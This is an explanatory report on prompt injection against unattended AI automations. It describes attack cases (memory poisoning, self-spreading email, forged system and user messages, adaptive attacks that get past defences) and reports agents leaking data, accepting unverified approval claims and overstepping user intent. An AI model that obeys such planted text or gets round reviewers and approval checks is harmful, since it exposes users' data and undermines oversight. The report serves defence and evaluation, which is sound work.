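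To keep hostile emails from writing to memory, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connected app. Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the email. The researchers also altered a medical history stored in memory, after which ChatGPT gave harmful advice. No data left the account in that case, and a user might never connect the bad advice with a file she had shared weeks before.

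Even if the form automation doesn't use memory, hostile text can persist in a customer record. Suppose the employee adds a step that saves each inquiry in the drive. The visitor's text is then stored among the company's own files, and it stays there even if the employee deletes the automation. When a colleague later asks the assistant for an overview of new customers, the assistant reads the text in an internal document and could follow its instructions using her permissions.

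An attack could spread more quickly through the team's chat. If another employee has a task that starts when a message appears in that channel, the first automation's post could trigger it. A filter that accepts only colleagues' messages would let the post through, because it comes from a colleague's account. This is harder than a direct attack because the first model would have to copy the hostile part of the inquiry into its summary, but an instruction to quote the visitor's message in full would be enough to cause that.

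### How an attack spreads

ZombieAgent also had a version that spread by email. The hostile message contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the user's inbox and leak them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same message to each address. Radware (2026) called this version "worm-like", after computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine.

In this version the attacker sends the new emails, so a spam filter or a rule about senders might stop them. But an assistant that can send email could forward the message to the next victim, who would then receive it from somebody she knows. A trigger limited to colleagues' addresses would accept it. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrates this in a laboratory setup, not on a commercial mail service, using test email assistants that copied the hostile text into their replies.

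Such an attack grows only if each hijacked assistant hijacks more than one other on average. If each one sends the message to 50 people, more than 2 percent of them must have an assistant that reads the message, follows it and passes it on. That is hard to reach while few people connect an assistant to their inbox and most of those assistants don't follow the message. Event triggers affect the attack's speed more than this threshold. ZombieAgent had to wait at each stage until someone asked ChatGPT about their email, which could take days, whereas an automation that starts on every new email could pass the message on within minutes.

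## How often these attacks succeed

The attacks on commercial assistants show that a stranger's text can take over a run, but not how often this would happen. Measured success rates for recent models range from 0 percent to more than 90 percent. Much of that variation arises because the tests differ in how many attempts the attacker gets, whether he can learn from his failures, and what the assistant can do.

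### How researchers measure resistance

A test has a task, some tools and a planted instruction. For the form automation, the task would be to look up the visitor and post a summary, and the planted instruction might be to post the whole customer list. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted.

A good test also measures how much useful work the assistant still completes. An assistant that refused to read any form message would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless to the sales team.

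The best-known test is AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank, and combines 97 ordinary tasks with planted instructions to make 629 security test cases. It measures how many tasks the assistant completes with and without an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. Software checks the simulated accounts afterwards, so the score doesn't depend on the assistant's report of what it did.

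Older attack methods now rarely succeed on AgentDojo. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested three automated methods against agents running Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. None succeeded in more than 0.7 percent of attempts on AgentDojo, and none succeeded at all on AgentDyn, a newer test with longer and less predictable tasks. One of the methods had reached a 68 percent success rate on AgentDojo against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, by a slightly different measure.

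### Figures for recent models

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which Claude Opus 5 did better than every other model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures for its GPT-5.6 models. VentureBeat reports results for the older Claude Opus 4.6 with and without safeguards, which are extra defences around the model.

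| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
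| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

In the Opus 4.6 rows, the model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a computer through its screen. A single number for a model therefore means little. Anthropic lists its tests of this kind under robustness against adaptive attackers, who change their approach when an attack fails.

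The Gray Swan figures are probably the most relevant to the form automation, because they cover prompt injection in general and include repeated attempts. The result for OpenAI's model, which is the relevant one for a company that uses ChatGPT, was ten times as high as the result for Opus 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but it does not prove that the success rate is zero. If each scenario counts as an independent trial, a true success rate of 2.3 percent would still produce no successes about one time in twenty.

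OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its rules, so the claim is weak evidence of how well Astra resists indirect attacks, such as instructions a stranger submits through a form. In OpenAI's results, Sol was much worse at resisting indirect attacks. It failed on 3.77 percent of them, compared with about 0.05 percent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions.

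### Training a model to rank instructions

The main defence inside a model is an instruction hierarchy, which the model learns in training and which ranks text by its source. The ranking depends on the role the platform gives each part of the input, such as "system" for the developer's rules, "user" for the person's request and "tool" for the results of tool calls. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, a model that learns to find successful attacks.

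This training helps only if the platform assigns the roles correctly. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 products that add a customer service chatbot to a website and were used by more than 10,000 sites. The industry also calls these products plugins, though ChatGPT's plugins bring outside services into the chatbot.

Eight of the products, used on about 8,000 websites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. A visitor could therefore forge earlier messages, and in most cases these could include system messages. Fifteen products could copy text from the website into the chatbot's input without separating the owner's words from customer reviews, and seven gave retrieved text the system role. Of 100 randomly chosen shops that used the most popular product, 13 had chatbots that already drew on customer reviews.

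The researchers then built a simulated shop chatbot and tested 11 models, with ten runs for each setup. In one attack, a visitor tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link in a company-wide Slack channel. With OpenAI's models, this worked in at most 2 percent of runs on average when the attack came in the user role. When the visitor forged a system message, it worked in 30 to 60 percent of runs, depending on the shop owner's instructions. With Google's models, the attack worked almost every time, even without a forged system message.

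Stricter instructions from the owner made it harder to use the chatbot for unrelated work such as coding, but they did little to protect the Slack tool. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The problem with roles still matters for event triggers, because a platform that put a form message in the user role would give the visitor's words the same rank as the employee's.

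### Scanning and marking the incoming text

Defences around the input don't require changes to the model. They include classifiers, which try to block hostile text, and spotlighting, which marks for the model where untrusted text begins and ends. Microsoft uses the two together, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

A method called MELON runs the task a second time with the user's request hidden. If the model makes the same tool call, the outside text probably caused it. In the form automation, a search for all customers would be suspicious if the model also made it without seeing the employee's instruction.

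Classifiers work best on attacks that are easy to recognize. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails in which the two versions differed by one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, and the other said that an automatic reply would be fine. Two classifiers from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

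This test was hard because nothing in an email proves whether the user gave permission. But a classifier that reads only a form message has the same problem.

Training can fail in a similar way. The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained to resist prompt injection. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama sent an unauthorized reply to 54 percent of the emails with the false claim, and SecAlign replied to 88 percent. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 more conventional attacks written for a public contest. SecAlign's training therefore did not leave it vulnerable to attacks in general, but it did not teach the model to check who had given permission. SecAlign warned the user about 55 percent of the contest attacks, and Llama about 90 percent.

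### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers used automated search and human attackers to adapt their attacks to each defence, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

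This gap persists in newer models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to an assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had no authorization from its user to send anything. When an email failed, a second model explained why, and the first model revised it. They tested 150 scenarios, with three series of up to 15 emails in each.

The assistant eventually sent a message in 96.7 percent of the scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent with the original emails. The most common trick was forging an earlier message from the user inside a quoted email thread. The best emails also worked unchanged on other models, in 63 percent of cases with GPT-5.4 and 93 percent with Gemini 3 Pro.

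These rates overstate the danger in some respects. The attacker knew the assistant's system prompt, which told the assistant to send messages without asking whenever that seemed appropriate. Any sent email also counted as a success, even a harmless confirmation. Someone attacking through the contact form would know far less. But because emails that worked on one model also worked on others, that person could refine a message on their own copy of a similar automation before submitting it once.

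He and colleagues achieved much higher success rates than the older methods by searching the whole agent for weak points. Their system, ASPIRE, maps the routes by which outside text could lead to an action, tests them, and uses each result to choose the next tests. It succeeded in 52 to 54 percent of its tests on AgentDojo with Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target. With spotlighting, MELON or a classifier switched on, the rate was still 42 to 51 percent. In one case, hostile text in the title of a Slack channel with no messages led the agent to invite outsiders to the workspace.

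ASPIRE writes the user's request as well as the hostile text, and it returns to routes that have already worked, so the 54 percent is not the chance that a stranger's message would take over an automation. Its results still show that the older methods scored near zero partly because their search was narrow.

### Whether failure is unavoidable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose the form automation could email customers their order history. An honest customer and an impostor could submit the same message, saying that their email address has changed and asking for the history to be sent to the new one.

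If the assistant sees the same information in both cases, it must send the history with the same probability, *q*, in both. It then wrongly helps the impostor with probability *q* and wrongly refuses the customer with probability 1 − *q*:

*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

The two error rates always add up to 100 percent, so at least one is 50 percent or more. Better training can change *q* but not the sum.

The mathematics is correct, and it would apply equally to a human clerk who had to decide from the message alone. The conclusion depends on three premises:

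- The action would be right in one case and wrong in the other.
- An attacker can produce everything the assistant sees in the honest case.
- The assistant must decide without any further check.

According to the paper, its theorem doesn't prove that such a pair of cases exists in every deployment, and a trustworthy check can remove the ambiguity. For instance, the company could send order histories only to the address already in the customer's record. The impostor's message would look just as convincing, but the history would go to the real customer. The assistant could also leave the decision to an employee, though this would cause a delay.

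Other deployments avoid this problem because no honest message could justify the action an attacker wants. For example, no contact form inquiry is a good reason to publish the customer list, so a rule against publishing it blocks nothing legitimate. The original form automation only needs to run a search and post to one channel, so the company can forbid almost everything an attacker would want.

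Some ambiguity remains, since a visitor can still trigger a lookup of another customer. Under the theorem, this is an error, however little harm it does. The paper's title is therefore too pessimistic about narrow automations, though it is a fair warning about an assistant that answers a whole inbox on its own judgment.

### Tests of runs that an event starts

Most of these tests begin with a user's request. The tests closest to an event trigger are in *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where several scenarios use forged system events or incoming emails. The benchmark covers 10 open-source agent applications and 46 attack scenarios. It evaluates automated attack tools rather than models, and it checks each application's records to see whether an attack worked.

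So far, the researchers have reported only two attacks, both carried out with a tool called Promptfoo. The first targeted Letta Code, a coding agent that starts when someone opens an issue or posts a comment in a code repository. Promptfoo sent ten messages, written as if from a colleague, that asked for a secret key under various pretexts. The agent never revealed the key, but it ran a login test, and the result gave Promptfoo a better pretext for its next request.

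The second attack succeeded. An ordinary member of a group chat asked an agent for figures from a confidential memo held by another agent. The first agent refused until the member claimed, in the fourth message, that a project lead had approved the request. The agent accepted this claim without checking it and, after a fifth message, fetched the figures and posted them to the group. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this kind of unverifiable claim.

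One success and one failure are too few to estimate a success rate. In both cases, the attacker could also read the agent's replies, which a visitor to a contact form can't do. Zenity and Capsule attacked Copilot Studio agents that started without a user, but these were demonstrations and don't give a rate either. The public evidence therefore shows that unattended runs are vulnerable, but not how often attacks on them would succeed. The chance per attempt may be similar to that in other tests, since the model reads much the same text whether or not the employee is at her desk.

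### What repetition does to a small rate

Even a low rate can be a problem when an attacker can start as many runs as he likes. If each hostile event succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1 percent and *n* = 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. That chance passes 50 percent after about 693 attempts. Only hostile events count towards *n*.

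Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the probability that the next will succeed. We can check this assumption against published results. The table uses the Gray Swan and Opus 4.6 figures, and those for an older model reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success on 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
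|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the success rate every time, most of all after many attempts. A likely reason is that *p* differs between scenarios, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and failing repeatedly in others. In an extreme case, one automation in a thousand would obey every hostile message and the rest would obey none. The average success rate would then be 0.1 percent after either one attempt or a thousand. This shouldn't reassure a company much, because it doesn't know which kind of automation it has.

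If an attacker learns from failed attempts, *p* rises, so the formula can also give too low a figure. This is more likely if the automation answers visitors by email.

Detection can help a great deal. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability *d* of being noticed, and the company then stops the attack for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's total chance of success is:

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

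With *p* = 0.1 percent, a detection rate of 1 percent limits the attacker's chance of success to about 9 percent, and a rate of 10 percent limits it to about 1 percent. To achieve this, the company would have to pause the automation or change what it can do, because blocking his email address isn't enough.

A limit on the number of runs only slows an attacker down. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds and the limit is 20 runs a day, his chance of success on any one day is about 2 percent, and a thousand attempts take 50 days. The delay is useful if somebody reads the logs during those weeks. The limit also lets him shut out real customers without a successful injection, because 20 junk messages each morning would use up the day's runs.

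## Approvals and restrictions that platforms offer

A platform can still stop a harmful tool call after a hostile message has led the model to request it, because the platform's own software carries out the call. ChatGPT has several such checks. Some apply when an employee connects an app or an administrator sets the rules, and others apply just before a call or after it.

| Control | Who sets it | What enforces it |
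|---|---|---|
| Consent to an app's access | The user, from what the plugin requests | The connected service, which checks the token |
| Workspace rules | An administrator | ChatGPT's software |
| Tool labels | The plugin's developer | Nothing directly; OpenAI checks the labels at review |
| Approval prompts | The user or an administrator | ChatGPT's software holds the call until a person decides |
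| Automatic review | Mostly the platform | A model decides, and software blocks the call if it refuses |
| Link restrictions | The platform | The platform's software |
| Logs | The platform | Nothing; they record calls without stopping them |

### Consent and workspace rules

A user who connects a Google app to ChatGPT has to accept every permission it requests or go without the app. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* tells users who left a permission out to try again and choose "Select all" on Google's screen. The separate decision on each permission that Punto Informatico described therefore isn't available for Google apps. The connected service strictly enforces the permissions the user grants.

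The employee also consents only once. She may have connected her drive to find old presentations, and the same consent covers the form automation she builds six months later.

In a company workspace, an administrator decides for each role whether members can install a plugin or get it by default. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes further settings for the apps inside a plugin, including which actions ChatGPT may take and which need approval. If these settings cover Netlify's tools individually, an administrator could allow the one that reads form submissions and switch off the ones that publish websites. This is a strong control, because ChatGPT would block the publishing call however persuasive the visitor's message was.

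But the rule applies to a role, and the same employee may need to publish the website herself. If her role allows publishing, her unattended runs may be able to publish it too.

Administrators can also overlook settings. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* notes that many apps are on by default in the Business plan, while new Enterprise workspaces start with a selected set. Some workspaces keep a synced copy of a drive's contents for faster searching, and restricting the drive's direct actions does not necessarily limit what ChatGPT finds in that copy. An administrator who switched off the drive's search tool might wrongly believe that ChatGPT could no longer find the customer records.

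The connected service can have its own administrators. Slack's *A Code Channel Is Just a Channel*, which is about coding agents, describes agents that join as apps with their own bot user and a set of scopes that an administrator approves. The form automation would benefit from this approval only if the chat plugin posts as a bot rather than as the employee.

### Labels that developers put on tools

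Developers label each tool so that ChatGPT can identify risky calls and decide when to ask for approval. Three labels indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something, and whether it reaches external systems or creates public content.

OpenAI requires developers to label any tool that sends data out as a write action, including tools that post messages or upload files. ChatGPT can then ask for confirmation or show a preview. Developers have to justify every label when they submit a plugin, and wrong labels are a common reason for rejection.

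A read-only label doesn't restrict the code on the developer's server, so a tool with that label could still delete a record. An accurate label can also mislead the user. A plugin that tidies up phone numbers changes nothing, so its developer could honestly call it read-only, but every call sends the developer whatever the model puts into the inputs. A user who lets read-only tools run without asking her is therefore also letting their developers receive her data.

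### Approval prompts in ChatGPT

ChatGPT has four approval settings, which OpenAI describes for administrators:

- **Always ask** requires approval even for reading.
- **Allow read actions** requires approval only for changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions** lets ChatGPT make minor changes by itself. Riskier ones may need approval, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- **Allow all actions** removes the prompts for one app, where the app supports it.

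The third setting is the default. OpenAI warns that the fourth carries elevated risk and omits it from the standard menus for a whole account or workspace.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending a message, editing a file, changing who can access something and sharing sensitive personal information among the actions that may need additional review. Under the default setting, the form automation could probably search the drive without asking for approval. Posting the summary, the step that makes the automation useful to the sales team, may need a person's approval because it sends a message containing a customer's details.

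An approval prompt can show the action an assistant is about to take, but the user has to work out the reason for it. For example, "Post this summary to the sales channel" looks the same whether the summary came from an honest inquiry or from a visitor who had just supplied new bank details for a customer.

### How people answer the prompts

The best public figures on how often users approve permission prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, later reported 97 percent.

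Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate alone is little evidence that users approve without reading. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude showed them before it started work, so they evidently read some of what the tool asks them to approve, though they may stop reading after dozens of requests to run commands.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The 1,053 paid testers were told it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

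The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and less reason to read carefully. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer. The figure for professionals guarding their own data could be much higher than 13.6 percent, but it would have to be several times higher before anyone should rely on prompts alone.

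Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either used a mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

If the company's form received 20 inquiries a day, the employee would see 100 nearly identical prompts a week. If habit builds up over days as it did within the testers' sessions, she would pass the 50-prompt mark on Wednesday.

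### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a second model that approves or refuses a call in place of the user. Anthropic's reviewer for Claude Code, part of what it calls auto mode, works like this:

1. Fixed rules let some calls through, such as reading a file or editing one inside the current project.
2. For the other calls, a fast check answers only yes or no, and it leans towards blocking.
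3. If the fast check objects, the reviewer considers the call again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the reviewer refuses, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task.

The reviewer reads the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the calls' results or Claude's explanations. A hostile message in a tool result therefore can't reach the reviewer directly. A separate program scans incoming text for prompt injection and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

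With this design, the reviewer would see the employee's standing instruction and the model's proposed search. The reviewer would notice a search for every customer in the drive, since the employee asked only for the person who filled in the form. But the reviewer couldn't tell whether "Dana Reyes" was the name in the form or a name from instructions in the visitor's message. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injection.

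This protection would fail if the platform put the form submission in the user role, because the reviewer would then read it.

#### What reviewers miss

In the controlled study, Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0 to 10.4 percent, a reduction that hardly justifies a prompt for every call.

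The reviewer did somewhat worse on real cases. It missed 17 percent of the 52 actions Anthropic had collected in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

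This weakness matters for automations because a standing instruction is permission given in advance, and it is often vaguely worded. An instruction to "send the team anything useful about the visitor" could seem to permit nearly any disclosure.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the permission were not. The reviewer's miss rate was far above Anthropic's figure, at 81 percent across 128 scenarios according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* This was partly because Claude could cause the same harm by editing project files, which the fixed rules allowed without review. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so ordinary use should produce far fewer misses, but the exemption for file edits is a real gap.

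Anthropic also paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with no reviewer and 5.83 percent of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time with no reviewer, so most of the gap between the two companies came from the models rather than the reviewers. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, and it may do better.

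#### How much interruption they save

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool Codex with a set of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 ran inside a sandbox, a restricted environment on the computer, and needed no approval. The user would have been prompted to approve the other 720, but Auto-review examined them instead and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3.

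The sandbox was mainly responsible for that result, and plugins have no close equivalent. When a plugin posts a message to the team's chat, the message takes effect immediately on another company's servers, where the platform can't contain it.

Anthropic is now moving its reviewer from programming to everyday use. On October 22, 2026, the company announced that the reviewer would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its paid plans, starting the following week. All the miss rates above come from Claude Code, so they may not apply to customer records and email.

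### Link restrictions and logs

Software enforces ChatGPT's restrictions on outgoing links, so they work without the user's involvement and a persuasive message can't override them. But the ZombieAgent attack got around them by using links that ChatGPT didn't have to alter, and the restrictions don't apply to emails or chat posts.

The last control on a call is logging. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* states that the company's compliance log platform, available to large customers, records all app calls. Individual users can review their automations' runs in ChatGPT's Scheduled tab.

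Logs help only if somebody reads them. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how an AI system sorts alerts about the company's own coding agents into expected behavior, honest mistakes and activity that needs attention. The security team then reviews the system's analysis. A small sales team probably has no such arrangement and might not notice a strange search until a customer complained.

### When nobody is there to answer

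Approval prompts assume that someone is present. If an unattended run reaches an action that needs approval, the platform can stop the run, skip the action, hold it until a person returns, or rely on consent the user gave earlier. Each choice has a cost:

- **Stopping** is safe, but the sales team doesn't get the inquiry.
- **Skipping** lets the run finish, though perhaps without its most important step, and the model may look for another way to do the same thing.
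- **Waiting** keeps a person in charge but builds up a queue. An employee who finds 40 pending posts on Monday morning has every reason to approve them all.
- **Advance consent** lets the automation work as intended, and it also lets a hijacked run act without anyone seeing it.

Claude Code combines the first two. When the reviewer refuses a call, Claude continues and tries something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. In headless mode, where it cannot ask, it ends the process. Ending the process is sensible for a form automation where each inquiry would have its own run, because a hostile visitor could end his own run without affecting the next customer's.

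Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets the person who builds an automation add an approval step, which sends a request to a named colleague and holds the action until they answer. Without this step, the agent normally needs no approval beyond the builder's decision to give it the tool. Zenity's replica of the customer service agent worked this way, and it emailed out customer records without asking anyone.

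In Google's Workspace Studio, users consent mainly by turning on a flow whose steps they have set. This consent is narrower than approving a whole tool. The Gemini assistant asks users to confirm some actions before it takes them, but this helps only while they are in the conversation.

ChatGPT relies on advance consent for every action that the approval settings let through. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, users review the trigger, the condition and the instruction before a task begins, but at that point nobody knows which calls the model will make. It is less clear what happens when a triggered task needs approval while the user is away. ChatGPT may refuse some actions without showing a prompt, and the employee would then see only that no summary had arrived.

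She can test this harmlessly by submitting the form herself, leaving the chat app on a setting that requires approval, and closing ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends trying a task in an ordinary chat first. That helps improve the summary, but it doesn't test this problem because she would be there to answer the approval prompt.

Advance consent would be much safer if it could be limited to specific actions. The employee wants to allow one kind of post in one channel, but ChatGPT's approval settings work by app and level of risk. Research systems have rules that can grant the narrower permission.

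CMOtech US reported in June 2026 that unattended scheduled tasks in ChatGPT may pause automatically after a period of inactivity. If this also applies to event-triggered tasks, it would eventually stop forgotten automations.

### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for users at higher risk (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). In June, it began offering the setting on personal accounts, including free ones (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*).

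The setting limits the ways in which ChatGPT can send data out. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it does this "deterministically". In other words, software blocks the request every time, whatever the model has decided. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the effects:

- ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date.
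- It may not show images in its answers.
- Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out long tasks on the web, are off.
- It can't download files to analyze, although users can still upload them.
- Users can't let code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing panel, connect to the network.

Memory, file uploads, conversation sharing and Codex's network access stay on. A hostile instruction in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make the model give a wrong answer, and an instruction that gets into memory can stay there.

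#### What happens to plugins and automations

Lockdown Mode's effect on plugins depends on the account. On personal and self-managed Business accounts, it originally blocked live access to connected apps and all write actions, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported in June. By December, OpenAI's page said the mode blocked these only when they conflicted with its protections. ChatGPT's finance and shopping features don't work in Lockdown Mode.

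OpenAI's list of restrictions doesn't mention triggered tasks. The form automation would probably still fail on a personal account, because it needs to search the drive live and post to the chat. The restrictions are therefore a major drawback for a user who wants automations, but a minor one for somebody who mainly asks ChatGPT about confidential documents she has uploaded herself.

In a workspace with an administrator, the administrator chooses which apps and actions remain available in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises against allowing untrusted apps, and against allowing write actions in trusted apps unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. Posting to a private sales channel might meet this condition, but publishing a website never would. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data, but OpenAI warns that it still gives the chatbot the data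 an attacker wants.

This is good advice because administrators who follow it consider who can see the result of an action, which tool labels mostly leave out. But it makes the protection depend on the administrator's judgment. If she permits the chat tool without noticing that some channels include suppliers, Lockdown Mode won't correct the mistake.

Users with personal or self-managed Business accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* reports that it doesn't work with Developer Mode, which people use to test plugins that OpenAI hasn't reviewed. OpenAI's Q&A described prompt injection as "not currently a major risk" in June, but the December version called it a known risk when an AI system processes untrusted content.

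### How OpenAI secures its own persistent agents

OpenAI also runs agents that keep working without a person watching. On November 12, 2026, OpenAI's developer blog published *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*. OpenClaw is open-source software for an agent that stays active and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. OpenAI names five elements that it combines to run such agents:

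- **Trusted control-plane services.** A control plane is the software that manages the agents, for example by starting them and giving them access. It has to be separate from the agent, or a hijacked agent could change its own permissions.
- **Codex sandboxing**, which limits the files and network connections that an agent's commands can reach.
- **Auto-review**, the automatic reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe.
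- **Agent identity**, which, like a service account, can separate an agent's permissions and log entries from those of the employee it works for.
- **Observability**, which means records detailed enough for staff to see what an agent did.

OpenAI uses five elements and doesn't rely on the model's training alone. None of the five requires a person to approve each action, and no measurement is given of how well they work together.

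The employee who builds the form automation in ChatGPT gets only some of these protections. The platform manages her runs and keeps records of them, but her plugins act through her own accounts, and a sandbox can't contain the effects of their calls on other companies' servers.

### Settings for the form automation

In a workspace with an administrator, the company could use today's controls as follows, where its plan and apps support them:

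| Setting | Choice | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Connect only Netlify, the drive and the chat | Each token still permits more than the task needs |
| Workspace rules | Switch off Netlify's tools for publishing sites and managing secrets | An employee who needs those tools for other work must use a different role or account |
| Approval for the drive | Allow read actions | A visitor can still cause a search for another customer |
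| Approval for the chat | Require approval, or allow all actions | With approval, the summary may never arrive; without it, a hijacked run can post anything |
| Lockdown Mode | Assign the role, and permit posting only if outsiders can't read the channels | Colleagues can still receive false information |
| Logs | Have a named person check the runs every week | She may find an attack days after it happened |

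The choice for the chat is the hardest, and a company that is unsure can avoid it by not having the automation post there. The assistant would write its summary in the task's results, and the employee would read it and post it herself. She might take an hour to get to an inquiry that the automation could have posted in a minute. But she would have a better reason to pay attention, because she would need to use the summary rather than just approve it.

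## Limiting which calls an automation may make

Several research systems can grant narrower permissions than ChatGPT's approval settings allow, such as one customer lookup and one post in one channel. They compare each tool call with a written policy before the call takes effect and block any call outside it, even if a visitor's message has completely taken over the model.

### A checker outside the model

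A call policy lists what the assistant may do. It can specify tools, their inputs (arguments), or the data that a call would reach. A checker, ordinary software between the model and the tools, uses fixed rules to compare every call with this list. The policy must be set before the model reads text from outsiders, or that text could influence what the policy allows.

The same limits are much weaker when written as instructions to the assistant. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer service assistants whose written rules forbid certain actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable booking. The booking tool accepts any correctly formed request, so if the model overlooks the rule, the cancellation goes through without an error. An instruction to "post only in the sales channel" would fail in the same way.

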